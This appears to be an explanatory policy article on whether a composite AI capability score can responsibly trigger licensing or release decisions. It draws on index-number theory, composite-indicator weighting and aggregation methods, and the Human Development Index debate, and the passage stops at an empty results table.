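# Can one composite capability score responsibly trigger AI licensing or permission to deploy?

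## What would it mean for a capability score to trigger a licence?

A composite capability score is one number that combines an AI model's results on several tests. Research groups and companies publish such scores to rank models. A licence is a permission that a person or firm must hold before doing something the law otherwise forbids. A rule linking the two could, for example, require a developer to get permission to release a model once it scores 70, or allow a model to do a job once it scores 70. Whether a government could responsibly adopt such a rule depends on what goes into the score and which decision it triggers.

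### Models, benchmarks, scores and thresholds

A model is the trained system at the core of a product such as a chatbot. It consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights (unrelated to the weights in an index). Just Security, an online law and policy journal, explains that drug approval is an imperfect pattern for AI because a drug is a discrete compound with a known formula, whereas a model is a mass of parameters. Nobody can reliably tell what a model can do from its parameters, so developers and regulators find out by giving it tasks.

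A benchmark is a standardised set of such tasks or questions, and the score on it is often just the percentage right. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how statutes identify the most advanced models, uses this definition and warns that it is notoriously difficult to build benchmarks that capture the varied abilities of a general-purpose model. One benchmark covers coding, another biology or legal reasoning. A composite score combines several benchmarks in an attempt to cover a wider range of abilities.

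Building a composite score requires someone to choose the tests (the components), how much each counts (its weight) and the formula that combines them (the aggregation rule). For example, suppose one hypothetical model scores 90 in general knowledge, 90 in coding and 30 in finding software vulnerabilities, while another scores 70 in all three. If the tests are weighted equally and averaged, both models score 70. If finding vulnerabilities counts for half the total and the other two tests for a quarter each, the first model drops to 60 and the second stays at 70, even though neither model has changed.

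A threshold is the value at which the legal consequence of a number changes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes threshold rules as comparing a quantity with a fixed value and giving more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Such rules are common outside AI. One of the report's examples is a US clean-air programme under which a chemical plant needs a permit once it emits, or could emit, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year.

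Some thresholds are triggers, meaning that crossing one has a legal effect without further judgement. Others are only screens, which select a model for closer review. The distinction is important for composite scores because a score that is far too flawed to use as a trigger can still be a decent screen.

As of December 2026, the main enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, do not use a composite score. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and reserve their strictest duties for developers with about $500 million or more in yearly revenue. The EU also starts from compute, as Maldonado (2026) explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Some proposals would use benchmark results. Maldonado asks Congress for a definition based on capabilities,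 and a US presidential order of June 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to use classified cyber benchmarks to set a threshold for a voluntary review scheme. California's law took effect in January 2026. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), New York's registration deadline is January 1, 2027, and Illinois's law takes effect in 2027.

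California's legislature once considered a trigger close to a general capability score. A bill that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model of that size on benchmarks "commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models. The clause specified no benchmarks or weights. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, its purpose was to keep the law from becoming outdated as developers learned to get more capability from less compute. The State Assembly later replaced the clause with a cost floor of $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill.

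### Scope, release and authority

A score could determine which models a regime covers, as the compute thresholds in the state laws do now. A model that crosses such a threshold can still be sold, but its developer takes on duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises these duties in the three states as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If the score misclassifies a model, the main effect is that its developer does unnecessary paperwork or skips paperwork it should have done.

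Release is a more serious decision, since it determines whether a particular model may reach the public, and a mistake either blocks a harmless product or lets a dangerous one out. The US government influenced several such decisions in 2026. In June, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The MONITOR Act, one of three bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would make approval a standing condition of release.

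The remaining decision is how much authority a system gets once it is in use, such as whether it may only draft a letter or also send it, or only suggest a dose or also order it. Some laws already regulate the use rather than the model, and Maldonado cites Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions as examples. A capability score is an awkward basis for this decision because it describes a model under test conditions, while authority is given to a whole system in a particular workplace, with its own tools, instructions and human supervisors. The same model may warrant broad authority in one workplace and none in another.

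Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can evaluate a model only once it exists. A measured score therefore comes too late to decide whether a training run needs a licence. The 2024 California clause avoided this problem by using reasonably expected performance, a forecast, instead of a measured score. A measured score is available in time for a rule that applies after training and before release.

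### Hazard use and competence use

In a hazard use, a high score is a sign of danger and triggers duties or a licence requirement. The clean-air permit works this way, as does the American limit of 100 parts per million on lead in children's products, another example from the California report. In a competence use, a high score is proof of fitness and earns permission or authority, as passing a driving test does. Rules about scope are nearly always hazard uses, and rules about authority are nearly always competence uses. Rules about release can be either, since a regulator might hold back a model that is too good at breaking into computers or one that is not good enough at the work its developer sells it for.

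The two uses give developers opposite incentives. Under a hazard use, a developer profits from a low score. EU law already gives some companies a reason to want one. As Maldonado explains, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold can rebut the presumption of "systemic risk" by showing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. Under a competence use, the developer wants the highest score it can get and will train for it.

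The use of the score also determines which error matters most. If the score is used to identify hazards, the main concern is a dangerous model that scores low, because it is released with no extra duties and perhaps nobody examines it again. If the score is used to establish competence, an unfit system could score high and be given authority it cannot handle.

If testers write clumsy instructions or run out of time, they may fail to draw out what a model can do, and its score will be too low. Under a competence use, this only delays a capable system until a second try, but under a hazard use it lets a dangerous model through. A score can also be too high, for example because test questions leaked into the training data. That leads to needless duties under a hazard use and misplaced trust under a competence use. Testers who want to err on the safe side therefore need to know which use the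 score will serve before they start.

The two uses also differ in how they treat a model with no score. Under a hazard line it can be deployed unless another rule prevents it, whereas under a competence line it cannot be deployed until it has a passing score.

Governments may well want to treat the same result as a reason both to review a model and to encourage its use. The June 2026 order singles out models with strong cyber abilities for early review, and the Federal Register text also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models, where appropriate, for their own defence. But a model can be very good at finding software flaws and have none of the qualities that make it safe to rely on in a hospital network. A companion memorandum on AI for national security, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, calls for the systems that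 agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

### What "responsibly" requires

"Responsibly" is a loose word. For a number with legal force, it comes down to five tests.

**The score should measure what the decision is about.** Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a threshold match the aim of the regulation by default. If the aim is to spare start-ups, a threshold based on headcount or revenue may work. If it is to discourage misuse of a particular capability, results on tests of that capability fit better. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how compute serves as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and how rules built on such layered proxies are prone to drift from their purpose. A capability score removes the need for compute as a proxy, but capability is still only a proxy for risk. A composite score adds another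 problem, because a broad average can barely change when the one ability that matters improves sharply. In an equally weighted index of twenty benchmarks, a 40-point rise on one benchmark raises the index by only two points.

A benchmark aimed at a single danger avoids that dilution. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is optimistic about this approach, and presents a government benchmark that can detect a dangerous threshold as a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order on AI. This argument supports measuring capabilities directly, but not averaging them.

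**The errors are known and tolerable.** Maldonado describes the two harms of a misplaced threshold as a compliance tax on developers of harmless models and a gap through which risky ones escape. The number of errors of each kind depends heavily on how rare dangerous models are. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a score puts 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones above the threshold. It flags 28 models, 19 of them harmless, and misses one dangerous model.

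The score is reasonable as a screen, since evaluators can examine 28 models closely instead of 200. If it triggers a licence requirement, however, it burdens about two harmless models for every dangerous one it catches, and whether missing one dangerous model is tolerable depends on what that model can do. Nobody can estimate these figures with much confidence for real AI models, because frontier laws address mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and there are very few such outcomes to check a score against.

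**The score would need to resist gaming.** Gaming means changing a score without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and credits training compute with being difficult to manipulate. Benchmark results don't have that reputation. Who does the measuring also matters. Bommasani and colleagues recall an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and cite research that found "widespread null compliance". Outsiders can in principle rerun a benchmark, which is an advantage over compute if they have access to the model and the developer has not prepared it for the test.

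**The value choices are open.** Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold has to be set at one point. No experiment can establish where that point should be, because it depends on how much danger a society will accept for how much benefit. The weights in a composite raise the same kind of question, but they are easier to overlook because a table of weights looks like a technical appendix. US agencies normally expose these choices by publishing a draft rule and answering public comments, which can take several months to several years. Keeping the choices secret is quicker. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without releasing it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

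**An affected party can contest the result.** To do that, a developer must at least know the threshold. A critic whose comments appear in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objects that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so if the threshold is classified, researchers will not know whether the order covers the model they are training. There are security reasons to keep cyber tests secret, but a regulator could withhold the questions and still publish the components, weights and threshold.

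A developer needs to know the threshold and also have somebody to appeal to. A US dispute over electric motors illustrates how an appeal might work. A federal statute regulated "small electric motors" without precisely defining "small", and in 2010 the Department of Energy set the range at 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough for the department to win under the doctrine of the time. The Supreme Court has since ended that deference. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a court today would weigh the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the statute, unless Congress had expressly told the agency to write its own. The manufacturers disputed a single horsepower range, but a developer could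 challenge a composite score's choice of components, every weight, the marking of the answers and the test conditions.

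## How are the weights in a composite index chosen?

A developer contesting a composite score has good reason to start with the weights, because they alone can determine the outcome. Suppose a regulator tests two models on cyber skills, biology, mathematics and writing, and sets the threshold at 60.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 60 | 90 |
| Biology | 60 | 25 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 55 |
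| Writing | 60 | 50 |
| Composite, equal weights | 60 | 55 |
| Composite, cyber 0.4 and the rest 0.2 each | 60 | 62 |
| Composite, biology 0.4 and the rest 0.2 each | 60 | 49 |

Model A scores 60 under any weights because all four of its results are the same. Model B scores below 60 with equal weights but above 60 when cyber has a weight of 0.4. B's other three results average 43.3, so if cyber has weight w and the other tests share the remainder equally, B's composite is 90w + 43.3(1 − w), which reaches 60 when w is about 0.36. If the composite were used to identify hazardous models, equal weights would place the extra duties on A but not B, even though B is far better at cyber tasks.

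Someone therefore has to justify choosing a weight of 0.25 rather than 0.4. Economists who measure prices have argued over a very similar choice since the nineteenth century.

### The index number problem

A statistician who measures inflation has to reduce thousands of price changes to one number. The usual way is to take a fixed basket of goods, work out what it costs at two dates and divide the later cost by the earlier one. The trouble is that people's baskets change. The Laspeyres index uses the old basket and the Paasche index uses the new one. With p for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the earlier and later dates:

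Laspeyres = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁

Suppose a household buys 10 loaves and 10 coffees at $1 each. Coffee then doubles to $2 while bread stays the same, and the household switches to 15 loaves and 5 coffees. The old basket cost $20 before and costs $30 now, a rise of 50 per cent. The new basket would have cost $20 before and costs $25 now, a rise of 25 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and Diewert (2021), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, calls the two formulas equally plausible. He shows that the Laspeyres index, which uses the old basket, normally gives the higher figure because people buy less of whatever has become relatively expensive. He also shows that it equals an average of the individual price changes, weighted by each good's share of initial spending, so choosing a basket is a way of choosing weights.

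The American economist Irving Fisher's "ideal" index multiplies the Laspeyres and Paasche figures and takes the square root, which gives a rise of about 37 per cent in the example. *The making of index numbers in the early 1920s* (Cruz e Silva and Almeida, 2020) describes how Fisher defended it as a formula fit for all purposes at a meeting of the American Statistical Association in December 1920. This contradicted Francis Edgeworth, who had written in 1888 that "there are as many kinds of average as there are purposes".

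Fisher's case rested on tests that a good index ought to pass. Four of the tests in this tradition are easy to state:

- Identity: if no price changes, the index shows no change, whatever people buy.
- Proportionality: if every later price doubles, the index doubles.
- Circularity: the rise from 2020 to 2022, multiplied by the rise from 2022 to 2024, equals the rise measured directly from 2020 to 2024.
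- Product: the price index multiplied by a matching index of quantities equals the change in total spending.

No index can pass all of these tests, though each sounds harmless. *An impossibility result*, part of an online text on price indices, cites a 1995 proof by Balk that three of them alone conflict: identity, circularity and the product test. Suppose a price index passes the identity and circularity tests. If people change what they buy while prices stay the same, the index for that period is 1, so adding the period to a chain of comparisons doesn't change the total. The index therefore cannot depend on quantities. Now suppose people buy exactly the same basket at new prices. The quantity index should be 1, so under the product test the price index must equal the change in the cost of that basket. But that change depends on how much of each good is in the basket, which contradicts the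 first result.

Eichhorn (1976), in *Fisher's Tests Revisited*, weakened Fisher's tests considerably and found that no index satisfies all of them, although for any smaller selection, some index does. The choice of formula therefore depends on which properties the user can do without.

Price statisticians are quite comfortable with this. Diewert (2020) concludes that Fisher's formula seems to pass more of the reasonable tests than its rivals. Six international bodies, including the World Bank and Eurostat, produced the theory volume of the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025). Its opening chapter, *Introduction*, concedes that nobody can identify the "best" index unambiguously. It adds that three leading formulas give much the same answer in many situations, provided no prices are missing and nothing fluctuates too much.

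An AI score has neither of these advantages. Price statisticians can weight bread and coffee by their shares of household spending, but people don't buy points of cyber or biology skill, so there are no spending shares to use. A model's results can also be as far apart as Model B's 90 and 25, in which case different weights give very different totals.

### Equal weights and expert weights

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to building composites. It states that "weights are essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them.

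Most composites use equal weights. This is still a choice, because it assumes that a point on one component is worth as much as a point on any other. It also makes the result depend on how the designer divides up the subject. If an index has three cyber tests and one biology test, equal weights give cyber three quarters of the total. Averaging within each field first would give the two fields equal weight, but the designer would then have to decide what counts as a field.

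A related problem arises when two components measure nearly the same thing, because the index then counts it twice. A designer can look for overlap by checking how closely the components' results correlate, but a high correlation doesn't prove that they measure the same thing. The OECD gives the example of an index of how ready businesses were for the internet. In 2003, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The two shares might have measured the same thing, or two different things that happened to go together.

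The main alternative is to ask experts. In a budget allocation, each expert spreads 100 points over the components and the designer averages the results. The OECD puts the practical limit at 10 to 12 components, beyond which people start to contradict themselves. In another method, experts compare components two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other on a scale of 1 to 9. Eight components require 28 comparisons, and the redundancy lets the designer measure how consistent each expert is.

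Both methods assume that experts know how much each component matters and that their answers express this. But an expert might put extra points on ozone emissions because governments have neglected them, which is a judgement about urgency. It is also unclear who counts as an expert. For a sustainable development index, the OECD suggests that ordinary voters should weigh the economy against the environment. How much a country should worry about cyberattacks compared with biological weapons seems to be a similar question, and AI researchers have no special authority to answer it.

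### Weights from harm or value

A regulator could instead derive the weights from what is at stake, which is the closest equivalent to using spending shares. Keynes criticised price indices that counted every product equally for ignoring how much each one mattered in people's budgets. A similar complaint applies to an index that counts writing as heavily as cyber skill when the purpose is to prevent attacks.

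Suppose a regulator estimates that an extra point on the cyber test adds $3 million to the expected damage from a model, and an extra point on any of the other three tests adds $1 million. The weights would then be one half for cyber and one sixth for each of the others. Model B would score about 67 and easily pass the threshold.

A strength of this method is that it ties the weights to the aim of the law. But it requires an estimate of the damage each point adds, and there have been very few AI disasters to base one on. A fixed weight also counts every point on a test equally, even though the damage per point may vary. Going from 20 to 30 on a biology test may make no practical difference, while going from 80 to 90 may give a novice the last step of a dangerous procedure.

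Weights should be easier to justify when the score is used to judge competence in a single workplace. A hospital can count how often staff would hand each kind of task to an AI system and estimate how serious a mistake on it would be. These estimates would be rough, but the hospital could correct them from its own records.

### Principal component analysis

Statistical methods try to get the weights out of the data, without asking anybody what matters. The best known is principal component analysis. (A "principal component" is a weighted sum that the method produces, and shouldn't be confused with the components of the index.) Applied to AI tests it would work like this:

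1. Put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per test, and rescale each column so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component.
4. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and carry on until there are as many sums as tests.
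5. Keep the few sums that account for most of the variation, and build the index weights from them.

Suppose, for example, that coding and mathematics results have a correlation of 0.8 and biology results are unrelated to either. The first principal component then gives coding and mathematics equal weights, gives biology a weight of zero, and accounts for 60 per cent of the total variation. An index based on that component alone would ignore biology because its results aren't correlated with the other two, even if biological weapons were the whole reason for the law. Adding the second principal component would bring biology back, but its weight would still depend on the pattern of results. A test that every model fails contributes nothing to the index until some model passes it, because its results don't vary.

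The OECD states that weights of this kind correct for overlapping information and do not measure importance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, add that these weights are difficult to interpret and explain, and report that they were replaced with a simpler approach in an index of product market regulation.

The method still depends on human choices. The OECD showed this with the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, using data for 23 countries. University enrolment in science and engineering received a weight of 0.16, but this fell to 0.02 when the OECD used a different standard way of extracting the underlying factors from the same data, called maximum likelihood. The weights also shift when new cases are added to the data. This is a serious drawback for a legal threshold, because one company's release could change the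 score of another company's model.

Basing the weights on correlations deals with double counting systematically and makes it hard for officials to adjust the weights to suit a particular firm. It is a sensible way to describe how models differ. But to set a licence threshold, officials must also decide which differences matter, and correlations do not show that.

### Rescaling

Index builders usually have to convert their components to a common scale before adding them up, and this can change the effective weights even if the official weights stay the same. A common method, min-max, sets the lowest result at 0 and the highest at 100. Suppose the models on the market score between 20 and 90 on a cyber test and between 50 and 60 on a writing test. After rescaling, each original cyber point is worth about 1.4 points and each original writing point 10. If the two tests have equal official weights,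 a one-point improvement in writing raises the composite seven times as much as a one-point improvement in cyber.

The scale can also change when a new model is tested. If a new model scored 100 in writing, the range would become 50 to 100, and an older model with 55 would drop from 50 to 10 on the rescaled test. The older model could then fall below a threshold it had previously met. The OECD notes that builders have to recalculate earlier scores when new data widen the range. A regulator could avoid this by writing fixed end points into the rule, but it would then have to justify the end points as well as the weights.

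Standardising scores, as in the first step of principal component analysis, has the side effect of giving extreme results more weight. A model that is excellent at one thing therefore gains relative to one that is fairly good at everything.

### Stated weight and real influence

Even when components are on a common scale, a component's weight may be a poor guide to how much it affects who ranks highest. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, all weighted equally. They measure a component's influence as the share of the variation in final scores that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed.

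In the first case the three ratings are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1 each. Publications then account for 78 per cent of the variation in the final score, and teaching and administration for less than 2 per cent each. In the second case the dean has standardised the ratings so that all three vary equally, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. Teaching then accounts for 66 per cent of the variation and publications for 23 per cent. (The shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because correlated ratings overlap.) A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications in a formula that appears to treat them equally.

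Paruolo and colleagues found the same thing in published rankings. In 2008, the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranked the world's universities on six indicators. The ratio of teachers to students, the main measure of teaching, had a stated weight of 0.20, but its actual influence was 0.09 after the six influences were rescaled to add up to 1. Employers' opinions of the universities had a stated weight of 0.10, but their influence works out at about 0.24 on the same figures.

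Adjusting the weights often fails to give each indicator its intended influence on the composite score. For five of the composites they studied, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would produce the declared importance. In four cases, at least one weight had to be negative, so a university or country would have lost marks for doing better on that indicator.

This finding needs some care when applied to a threshold. For a single model, the stated weight is accurate. If the cyber test has a weight of 0.2, ten more points on it raise the composite by two. Influence, however, describes what separates the models in a group. A regulator might give biology a quarter of the weight, tell the public that it matters as much as anything else in the index, and then find that coding and mathematics scores, which rise together, determine nearly all of the difference between models that cross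 the threshold and models that don't.

The official weights in the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index ranged from 11 to 33 per cent, but its four indicators were so closely correlated that they had roughly equal influence. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights little more than cosmetic. Weights matter less when results move together like this, but they still matter when results are uneven, as with a model that is unusually good at one dangerous thing.

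### The choice of average

Computer engineers discovered in the 1980s that the rule for combining scores could change a ranking even when the weights were equal. They timed machines on several programs and often divided each time by a reference machine's time before averaging. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace showed that using the arithmetic mean to average these ratios leads to mistaken conclusions.

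For instance, suppose machine X runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds and machine Y takes 20 seconds for each. Y's times are 2 and 0.5 times X's, which average 1.25, so Y appears to be 25 per cent slower. If Y is the reference instead, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and X appears to be 25 per cent slower. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. It is 1 whichever machine is the reference, so the machines tie.

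That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't make the tie right for every buyer. A buyer who needs to run each program once will wait 50 seconds with X and 40 with Y. Smith (1988) warned that single-number measures can produce "gross distortions of actual performance" even when they summarise tests on real programs.

### Checking how much depends on the choices

The OECD divides building a composite index into ten steps. The builder first defines the concept, selects the data, fills in missing values, studies how the components relate, and puts them on a common scale. The sixth step is to weight and combine them. The builder then tests how robust the result is, breaks the composite back down into its components, compares it with other measures, and presents it.

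Filling in missing values, which two statisticians quoted by the OECD call "both seductive and dangerous", deserves more suspicion in licensing than it gets in country rankings. If a developer has no biology result for a model, a statistician can estimate one from the model's other scores, but that would be a guess about the ability a regulator may be most worried about.

To test an index for robustness, its builder recalculates it with other defensible choices. This means dropping components one at a time, trying different scales, weights and averages, and publishing the range of results alongside the headline figure. When the OECD ranked the 23 countries in the technology index under five weighting methods, Finland came first every time. Norway came 12th with equal weights, 16th with weights based on experts' pairwise comparisons, and 5th under a method called "benefit of the doubt", which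 gives each country the weights most favourable to it. The ranking was stable at the very top and bottom but much less so in between, where a legal threshold could easily fall.

The OECD describes composites as a way to start a discussion, and for that purpose a rank that ranges from 5th to 16th does little harm. But Paruolo and colleagues mention composites that help determine which countries may borrow from international loan programmes, where a difference of a few places could cost a country money.

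The same check is easy to run on the two models. Dropping the biology test raises Model B's equal-weight score from 55 to 65, so it passes, but it still fails if any other single test is dropped instead. If the four weights were drawn at random, with every possible set equally likely, Model A would reach 60 every time and Model B about 30 per cent of the time. A regulator that published this figure beside B's score would accurately tell the developer that B's legal status depended on the weights.

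## When does strength in one area offset weakness in another?

Model B crosses the threshold of 60 if the regulator gives cyber enough weight. Its score also changes if the regulator keeps the weights equal but picks a different aggregation rule. The rule determines how far B's 90 in cyber can offset its 25 in biology.

In a weighted average, strength in one area offsets weakness in another at a fixed rate. A model that loses one biology point keeps its composite score if it gains cyber points equal to biology's weight divided by cyber's weight. That is one cyber point if the weights are equal, or half a point if cyber has a weight of 0.4 and biology 0.2. Because the rate is fixed, a model that drops from 5 to 0 in biology needs the same cyber gain as one that drops from 95 to 90.

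### The main aggregation rules

Other rules charge more when the lost ability was already weak. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, covers several of them with one formula, the generalised mean. For n components with results x₁ to xₙ and an exponent p:

Mₚ = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The lower the exponent p in a power mean, the less a high result can offset a low one. The power mean is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the minimum as p falls without limit and the maximum as p rises without limit.

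The table starts with the rule that allows the most offsetting. The last column shows how many extra cyber points B would need to keep its score if its biology result fell from 25 to 24.

| Rule | Formula for results a, b, c, d | Model A | Model B | Cyber points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | highest of the four | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | (a + b + c + d) / 4 | 60 | 55 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | (a × b × c × d)^(1/4) | 60 | 49.9 | 3.75 |
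| Harmonic mean | 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) | 60 | 44.8 | 15.9 |
| Minimum | lowest of the four | 60 | 25 | no number is enough |

Under the harmonic mean, B could not actually pay, because it is only 10 points short of full marks in cyber.

As with the weights, the choice of rule makes no difference to Model A. For other models, the choice matters more when their results are more uneven. The geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean by roughly the variance of the results divided by twice their average. B's results have a variance of 537.5 and an average of 55, so the estimated gap is 4.9 points, compared with an actual gap of 5.1.

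### Opposite rules for danger and fitness

The geometric mean seems cautious because a model needs balanced results to score well on it. That makes sense when the score is used to judge competence. A system with a mixed workload shouldn't gain authority through excellent coding if it can't follow written instructions.

Offsetting is a mistake when the score is used to identify hazards. With equal weights, B scores below A on the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and on the minimum, so any threshold on these measures that imposes duties on B also imposes them on A. The geometric mean hides B even more than the arithmetic mean does, and it responds less as the danger grows. If B improved from 90 to a perfect 100 in cyber, its arithmetic mean would rise by 2.5 points and its geometric mean by only 1.3.

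An exponent above 1 works the other way. With p = 3, B scores 63.7 and overtakes A. But a regulator worried about particular dangers hardly needs a mean at all. It can use an any-part rule, which sets a line for each component and takes effect when a model crosses any one of them. With a line of 80 on every test, B crosses on cyber and A doesn't cross anywhere. A competence use points towards a pass-every-part rule instead. With a required minimum of 50 on every test, A qualifies and B fails because of biology. (The US test of whether a bank is "well managed" and medical licensing examinations involve similar choices.)

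Whether strength in one area offsets weakness in another depends on how the abilities combine in use. Suppose each result is the percentage chance of completing one kind of step, and the steps are independent. If a system receives four kinds of request equally often, and mistakes on each are equally serious, the arithmetic mean is the share of requests it completes, which is 60 per cent for A and 55 for B. If a single job requires all four steps, the chance of finishing it is the product of the four results, or about 13 per cent for A and 6 for B. The geometric mean is the fourth root of that product, so it ranks systems by their chance of finishing the whole job. If an attacker needs only one of the four abilities and can choose which, only the highest result matters.

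This slightly complicates the advice on hazards. A biological attack might require scientific knowledge, planning and laboratory troubleshooting together, so a model that is very bad at planning would give limited help, at least to an attacker who can't plan either. A score for this danger could reasonably let strength in one part make up for little of the weakness in another. The any-part rule would then apply across dangers, so that a low score in biology never hides a high score in cyber.

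### The Human Development Index and the price of a year of life

The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries on life expectancy, education and income per person, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Until 2010 it combined the three using the arithmetic mean. The UN Development Programme then switched to the geometric mean, because the arithmetic mean treated the three dimensions as perfect substitutes. The change set off a dispute about how large a gain in one dimension should offset a given loss in another.

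Using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic mean can have only a small effect on a country's score. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), Benin gets 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean of these is 0.515, and the arithmetic mean would be 0.525.

The effect on the exchange rates was much larger. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy and keep the index unchanged. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, the amount was 51 cents. A policy that raised average income there by 52 cents a year and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised the country's index. The amount was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The richest country had 460 times the average income of the poorest,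 but the index valued a year of life there more than 17,000 times as highly. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the amount in all but eight of 169 countries.

The Zimbabwe figure is so low because the index uses a geometric mean, in which a small gain on a component near zero counts as a large proportional gain. Zimbabwe's income was close to the bottom of the scale, so a few cents could raise the index as much as an extra year of life did.

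Francisco Rodríguez, the head of research at the UN office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that improvements matter more the less a country has of something, which a constant exchange rate ignores. He also denied that the dollar figures put a value on life, because the index measures people's capabilities and societies may value other things too. On his reading, the high dollar figures for rich countries mean that extra income adds very little to capabilities there. He added that the new formula had barely changed the overall picture, since it lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world average.

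Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that this position was inconsistent. An exchange rate is the ratio of the marginal weights on two components, so anyone who objects to perfect substitution is already objecting to an exchange rate. He agreed that the old formula's assumption was dubious but proposed a different index that would relax it with less objectionable results. His later journal article, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), reports that the new formula also values extra schooling at many times its economic return. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls the criticism compelling.

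Ravallion's argument is stronger for a score with legal force. Rodríguez may well be right that capabilities are different from welfare, but a licensing rule applies the score's exchange rates between capabilities whatever its designers say the score means. Suppose a hospital regulator takes the geometric mean of two tests, and a system scores 90 on calculating doses and 10 on writing letters. If its letter-writing score rises to 11, its dose score can fall to 82 without lowering the composite. A regulator that wants to use a geometric mean should therefore publish examples of these trades, particularly for models near the threshold.

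### When is a model general-purpose?

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the choice of mean changes which models count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act. The Act imposes duties on providers of these models, which it defines as displaying "significant generality" and competently performing a wide range of tasks. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, proposes a way to measure generality but leaves the official threshold to the authorities.

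From a list of 14 cognitive abilities, they selected four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They accept that a different selection may be defensible.

They score a model on these domains using a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). First, a language model follows a written rubric to rate how much of each ability a question demands, on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way, on 18 scales. On a sample, the model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings agreed on by five people.

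The researchers then give the questions to the model under test. For each ability and each level of demand, they keep only the questions that demand no higher level of anything else, and work out how often the model succeeds. They fit a curve to these results and define the model's ability as the level at which it has an even chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

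Adding more hard questions to a benchmark lowers a model's average percentage score but should leave its ability, as measured by this method, about the same. The method also uses only one model's results at a time, so a new release from one company can't change another company's score, as it can with principal component analysis.

Burden and colleagues applied three means to the domain abilities of 15 models. These are some of the results:

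| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
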